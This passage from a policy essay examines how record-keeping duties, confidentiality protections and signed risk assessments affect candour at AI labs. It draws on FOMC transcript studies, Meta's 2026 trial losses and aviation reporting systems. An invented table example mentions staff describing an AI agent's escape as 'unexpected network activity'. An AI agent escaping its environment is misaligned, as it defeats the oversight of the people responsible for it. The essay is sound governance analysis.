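Publication can also make people work harder, because they don't want the public to read that they came unprepared. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for both effects. They studied the 19 members who were serving when Greenspan revealed the transcripts, from four years before to four years after. They split each meeting into a discussion of the economy, for which members prepared for weeks, and a discussion of how to set interest rates, in which they reacted to Greenspan's proposal.

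A simple comparison of before and after could mislead, because the economy changed too. The researchers therefore asked whether publication affected newcomers more than veterans, who already had established reputations and less to prove. For each measure of a member's speech, they estimated:

speech = member's usual level + meeting's usual level + a × experience + b × (experience, if after October 1993) + error

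The second term accounts for anything that affected everyone at a given meeting, such as a recession. If b differs from zero, publication changed how newcomers spoke relative to veterans. The last column below gives that extra change for a newcomer compared with a colleague with twenty more years at the Federal Reserve. Both columns are percentages of the average before the change.

| Measure | Average change | Extra change for newcomers |
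|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited, economy | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers cited, interest rates | +45% | +78% |
| Times a member spoke, interest rates | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked, interest rates | −29% | −52% |
| Estimated chance of agreeing with Greenspan | −1% (could be chance) | +3.5% |

After 1993, members brought more data and debated less. Newcomers raised a wider range of topics when discussing the economy, but kept closer to their colleagues' topics when discussing interest rates. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false date, October 1990, almost all of these effects disappeared, which suggests that the effects were not part of an older trend.

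The evidence is weaker on dissent than on preparation. Hansen and colleagues trained a statistical model on dissents that Meade had identified by reading the transcripts, then used it to estimate agreement from the topics a member discussed. When they used Meade's hand-coded dissents directly, the difference between newcomers and veterans was no longer statistically significant. The Federal Reserve also began lightly editing its transcripts after 1993, which may account for some of the average fall in short remarks and questions.

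To compare the two effects, the researchers measured each member's influence, scoring members highly if others, especially influential ones, later talked about the same topics. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on the measure, so the researchers concluded that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a newcomer who guessed what Greenspan would want to discuss next would also score highly.

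Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to measure whether publication improved the recommendations themselves. They modelled how members with different information, policy preferences and concern for their reputations would behave, and fitted the model to meetings from 1970 to 2008. On average, publication reduced dissent but raised the estimated chance that a member recommended the right policy. Recommendations improved in recessions but got worse in booms. According to the model, the main reason for these changes was that members suppressed their personal leanings to look competent and unbiased. These results depend on the model's assumptions about which policy was right, but they suggest that a committee with less open disagreement doesn't necessarily make worse decisions.

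The old transcripts also show what later readers gain from a full record. Meade's earlier study, *The FOMC* (2005), found that members disagreed about interest rates roughly 30% of the time in discussion, although they officially dissented in only 7.5% of votes. Anyone who had only the votes would have thought the committee far more united than it was.

### How far a lab resembles the committee

A lab's safety committee also consists of experts who forecast uncertain events and answer to a powerful chief executive, so the same pressures probably exist there. But the problem is worse for labs in some ways. The Federal Reserve taped its meetings anyway and was careful to do its business in them, while lab staff can simply call each other. The Federal Reserve's committee members risked embarrassment, but lab staff might also fear that their words would lead to a lawsuit against their employer.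 The studies also cannot show whether a lab would run fewer tests, because publication never gave the Federal Reserve's committee a reason to stop collecting economic data.

Other differences make the problem milder. The Federal Reserve promised to publish nearly everything its members said, with their names, on a known date. A retention duty only stops a lab from deleting its files, and a regulator or a court may be the only outsider who reads them. The counts by Swank and colleagues imply that publication after five years reduced voiced dissent by 44%, and retention alone would probably reduce it by less.

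How much preservation rules would discourage labs from writing things down depends on whether staff believe the files will stay closed. Members of the Federal Open Market Committee believed for years that no transcripts of their meetings existed, but transcripts had been kept and were later published. A lab employee could reasonably suspect that a later Congress would open files that an earlier one had promised to protect. So a statute should set who may read a file and when, and those rules should be hard to change for files that already exist.

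The Bank of England has a compromise that labs could adapt. Its rate-setting committee meets for two days, with free debate on the first and prepared statements on the second. Hansen and colleagues note that in 2015 the bank promised to publish transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. A lab could publish its signed assessments fairly early, but it shouldn't discard records of the free debate behind them. In the earlier example of the 4% estimate, the tester's objection to the shorter time limit was in a chat message. Messages like hers should go into escrow with a later release date, and only investigators should be able to read them before then.

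### Meta's internal research after the leak

Meta is now the most natural example for critics of disclosure to cite. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) reports that the company hired social scientists more than a decade ago to study how its services affected users. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked some of the company's internal findings about harm.

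In March 2026, Meta lost two jury trials in two days. A New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million in penalties, and a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said Meta's and YouTube's services had hooked her as a child, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The New Mexico jury found that Meta had failed to protect young users from sexual exploitation, according to Michigan Public's *What's next for Meta in the wake of trial losses and layoffs?* (2026). Jurors in both cases read internal emails, presentations, surveys and research, according to Eberly's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*. Brian Boland, a former Meta executive who testified at both trials, told Vanian that these findings seemed to contradict how Meta had portrayed itself in public.

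It is well documented that internal research helped plaintiffs win, but the evidence that Meta responded by doing less research is much weaker. A former employee told the New Mexico jury that the company suppressed internal safety research after Haugen's disclosures (Yuan, 2026, *Meta whistleblower testifies in New Mexico trial over online harms to children*). This is one witness's account, and the jury could have ruled against Meta without believing it. A count of Meta's safety studies before and after 2021 would be far better evidence, but it would have to come from Meta's own files.

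The further claim that the verdicts will make AI companies study their products less is speculation for now. Eberly reports it as a concern among researchers, who also worry that AI companies focus on technical questions about their models and pay less attention to how the products affect people, especially children. Even if that is right, companies might neglect such research because it's expensive or doesn't help them sell anything, rather than because they fear the courts.

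If the former employee is right, Meta's case supports the critics' claim that companies investigate less when they expect hostile readers, but not their conclusion about preservation rules. A leak and the threat of lawsuits exposed Meta's research, and both risks would remain even if the law let companies delete everything after a year. A company that wants to avoid a damaging paper trail already has reason not to commission such research.

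The plaintiffs in both cases also argued that Meta knew about risks and did too little about them. A company can weaken that argument by acting on its research and keeping proof that it did. Ignorance is only a partial defence, because outsiders may do the research instead. In New Mexico, the state also relied on evidence from a research centre affiliated with New York University, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). Outsiders can test a released AI model in much the same way, but they can't test one that a lab keeps for internal use, so labs can more easily remain ignorant of the risks of their internal models.

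### Protecting candour through confidentiality

Hospitals, airlines and factories face the same fear of hostile readers, and lawmakers have often responded by protecting safety reports from them.

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, an American hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a specialised safety organisation. Courts generally can't make the hospital hand that analysis over, and an injured patient can't use it in a malpractice suit, but the patient's medical records remain available as evidence.

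American aviation relies more on protecting individuals. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers about mistakes and near misses. It removes names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA collects the reports because pilots have more reason to trust an agency that can't suspend their licences.

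Many American states have also passed environmental audit laws since 1993. Some let a company that checks its own factories for violations keep the audit report out of court. Others exempt the company from penalties if it discloses the violations and fixes them. The federal Environmental Protection Agency has opposed keeping the reports secret, but it reduces its own penalties for companies that disclose violations.

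The measured effects of legal protections for reporting and auditing differ a great deal. Denmark guaranteed air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment in 2001, and reports rose from about 15 the year before to more than 900 in the first year of the new system. Many of the new reports presumably concerned minor events that controllers had not bothered to report before, so the increase overstates the gain in candour. A 1998 survey for the National Conference of State Legislatures found no clear sign that companies did more environmental audits in states with laws protecting those audits.

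These two cases suggest that protecting employees from punishment is more useful than protecting companies from embarrassment. A controller who fears losing her job will keep quiet about a near miss, while a factory owner may have other reasons to audit, such as avoiding an expensive accident. But two cases can't prove this, and neither figure measures accidents or pollution.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) also draws on aviation. It argues that reporting could strengthen safety culture at AI companies, and that a duty to report safety test results could deter them from rushing development. If so, outside readers would make labs more careful, contrary to the critics' third premise. This is also a prediction, and nobody has tested it on labs.

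Copying these systems exactly would defeat much of the purpose of preserving risk files. A report without names can help engineers fix a problem, but it can't show which executive read the warning. A privilege with no end date could keep a hospital's or a lab's analysis closed to historians forever. Removing names also works better in an industry with thousands of pilots than in one with a few labs, where a description of the model would often identify the company.

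### How a lab could avoid knowing

The critics' objection assumes that labs would otherwise investigate their risks candidly. Ezell and Bucknall argue in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (2025) that AI companies may already have incentives to avoid, conceal or distort information about those risks. They describe four kinds of practice, drawing on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries. The examples in the table are invented.

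| Practice | Example at a lab | What a retention duty would preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling what research happens | Nobody tests whether a model can help design a virus | Nothing, unless someone proposed the test in writing |
| Controlling who sees the results | A manager keeps an alarming score from the executives | The score, and perhaps the manager's instruction |
| Shaping how far people trust the evidence | The lab commissions a friendly review of its own alarming test | The original test and the review |
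| Avoiding any admission of risk | Staff call an agent's escape "unexpected network activity" | The logs, which describe the event more plainly |

A retention duty would help against three of these practices but would do little about the first, which critics expect it to encourage. To answer that objection, legislators need a separate rule requiring labs to investigate, because a longer or broader retention duty wouldn't address it.

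Ezell and Bucknall suggest seven kinds of policy: mandatory experiments, better scientific oversight, changes to the rules on liability and immunity, risk assessments by outsiders, limits on confidentiality, protection for people who report risks, and broader legal privileges. A law could both limit confidentiality and broaden privilege, though the two seem to conflict, by applying them to different documents. The limits on confidentiality could cover test results and signed decisions, which the lab must produce anyway, and the privilege could cover voluntary reviews in which staff criticise their own work.

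### Requiring labs to look

California, New York and the EU already require some assessments but give labs considerable freedom in how to do them. Connecticut recently went further in one respect. Its S.B. 5 requires large labs to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of all anonymised internal reports of catastrophic risk, according to Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026). This creates a dated record of what the leadership received, so a director could hardly claim later that the warnings never reached the board. However, the summary will be short and reassuring if staff stop filing reports.

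A stronger duty would list the dangers a lab must test for and require a numerical estimate for each. A named executive would sign the assessment and confirm that they had read any objections, or state that there were none. In the Federal Reserve studies, members who expected readers came with more data, which gives some reason to think that signatures would improve the work. But labs could respond with long, cautious documents that commit them to nothing. To prevent this, a regulator or outside evaluator could choose some of the tests after the lab has finished the model.

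Courts could add to the pressure by treating ignorance as a fault. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a paper on how to define what a company knows, argues that using an AI system for high-stakes decisions without validating it at all could be evidence of recklessness. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites an old American case in which a court blamed shipowners for lost cargo because their vessels had no working radio receiver. Most vessels at the time had none either, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, a lab that skipped a cheap test for a catastrophic danger could be negligent even if its competitors skipped it too.

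In the example at the start of this section, the lab was $400,000 better off without the test, so a fine would have to outweigh that gain. If a regulator had a 20% chance of noticing the omission, a $1 million fine, California's current maximum per violation, would cost the lab only $200,000 on average. The fine would have to exceed $2 million to give the lab a financial reason to run the test.

### Delay, limits on use in court and penalties for gaps

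Delaying publication may not be enough to protect candour. The Federal Reserve's members became more cautious even though readers would have to wait five years. A longer delay might help senior executives who will have retired by then, but it would do less for a 28-year-old tester who could still be looking for jobs in the industry in 2040. The Federal Reserve studies also found the largest changes among newcomers. The public version of a file could therefore identify junior staff by role, such as "biosecurity tester", while investigators could see the names. Executives who approve a release should remain identifiable to everyone.

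Legislators could also limit what plaintiffs may do with a document without limiting who may read it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, publishes its reports. The law bars people from using the board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages, but they can use the facts its investigators collect. Legislators could treat a lab's review of its own accident the same way. That would be better for later readers than leaving the most candid review under legal privilege.

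This protection should not extend to assessments written before a release. If it did, the families in the earlier example could not use the memo that gave a one in ten chance of failure, and the executives who ignored it would have little to fear from a court. It also should not apply when a state accuses a lab of deceiving the public, since the internal assessment may be the only way to prove that the public one was false.

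Penalties for gaps in the record would discourage labs from deleting documents or deliberately not writing them, but only where someone can identify the gap. A regulator can easily see that a lab has no signed assessment for a model it released, or that the results of a required test are missing, but not that two employees discussed a danger on the phone. If the law punished a lab for every unrecorded conversation, staff would record everything defensively, and a later reader would have to find one real warning among thousands of trivial ones.

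The penalty should therefore apply to a short list of documents that every lab must create: the test results, the estimate, the objections with the replies to them, and the signed decision. If one is missing, a court could presume that it was unfavourable to the lab, as with a lost test transcript. For these documents, this would reverse the incentive critics fear, because a lab would be worse off in court with no assessment than with one that records honest doubts. For informal messages, a lab should be penalised only if it deletes them early or tells staff to avoid writing things down. Employees would need legal protection to report such an instruction, since a careful manager would give it aloud and leave no written record.
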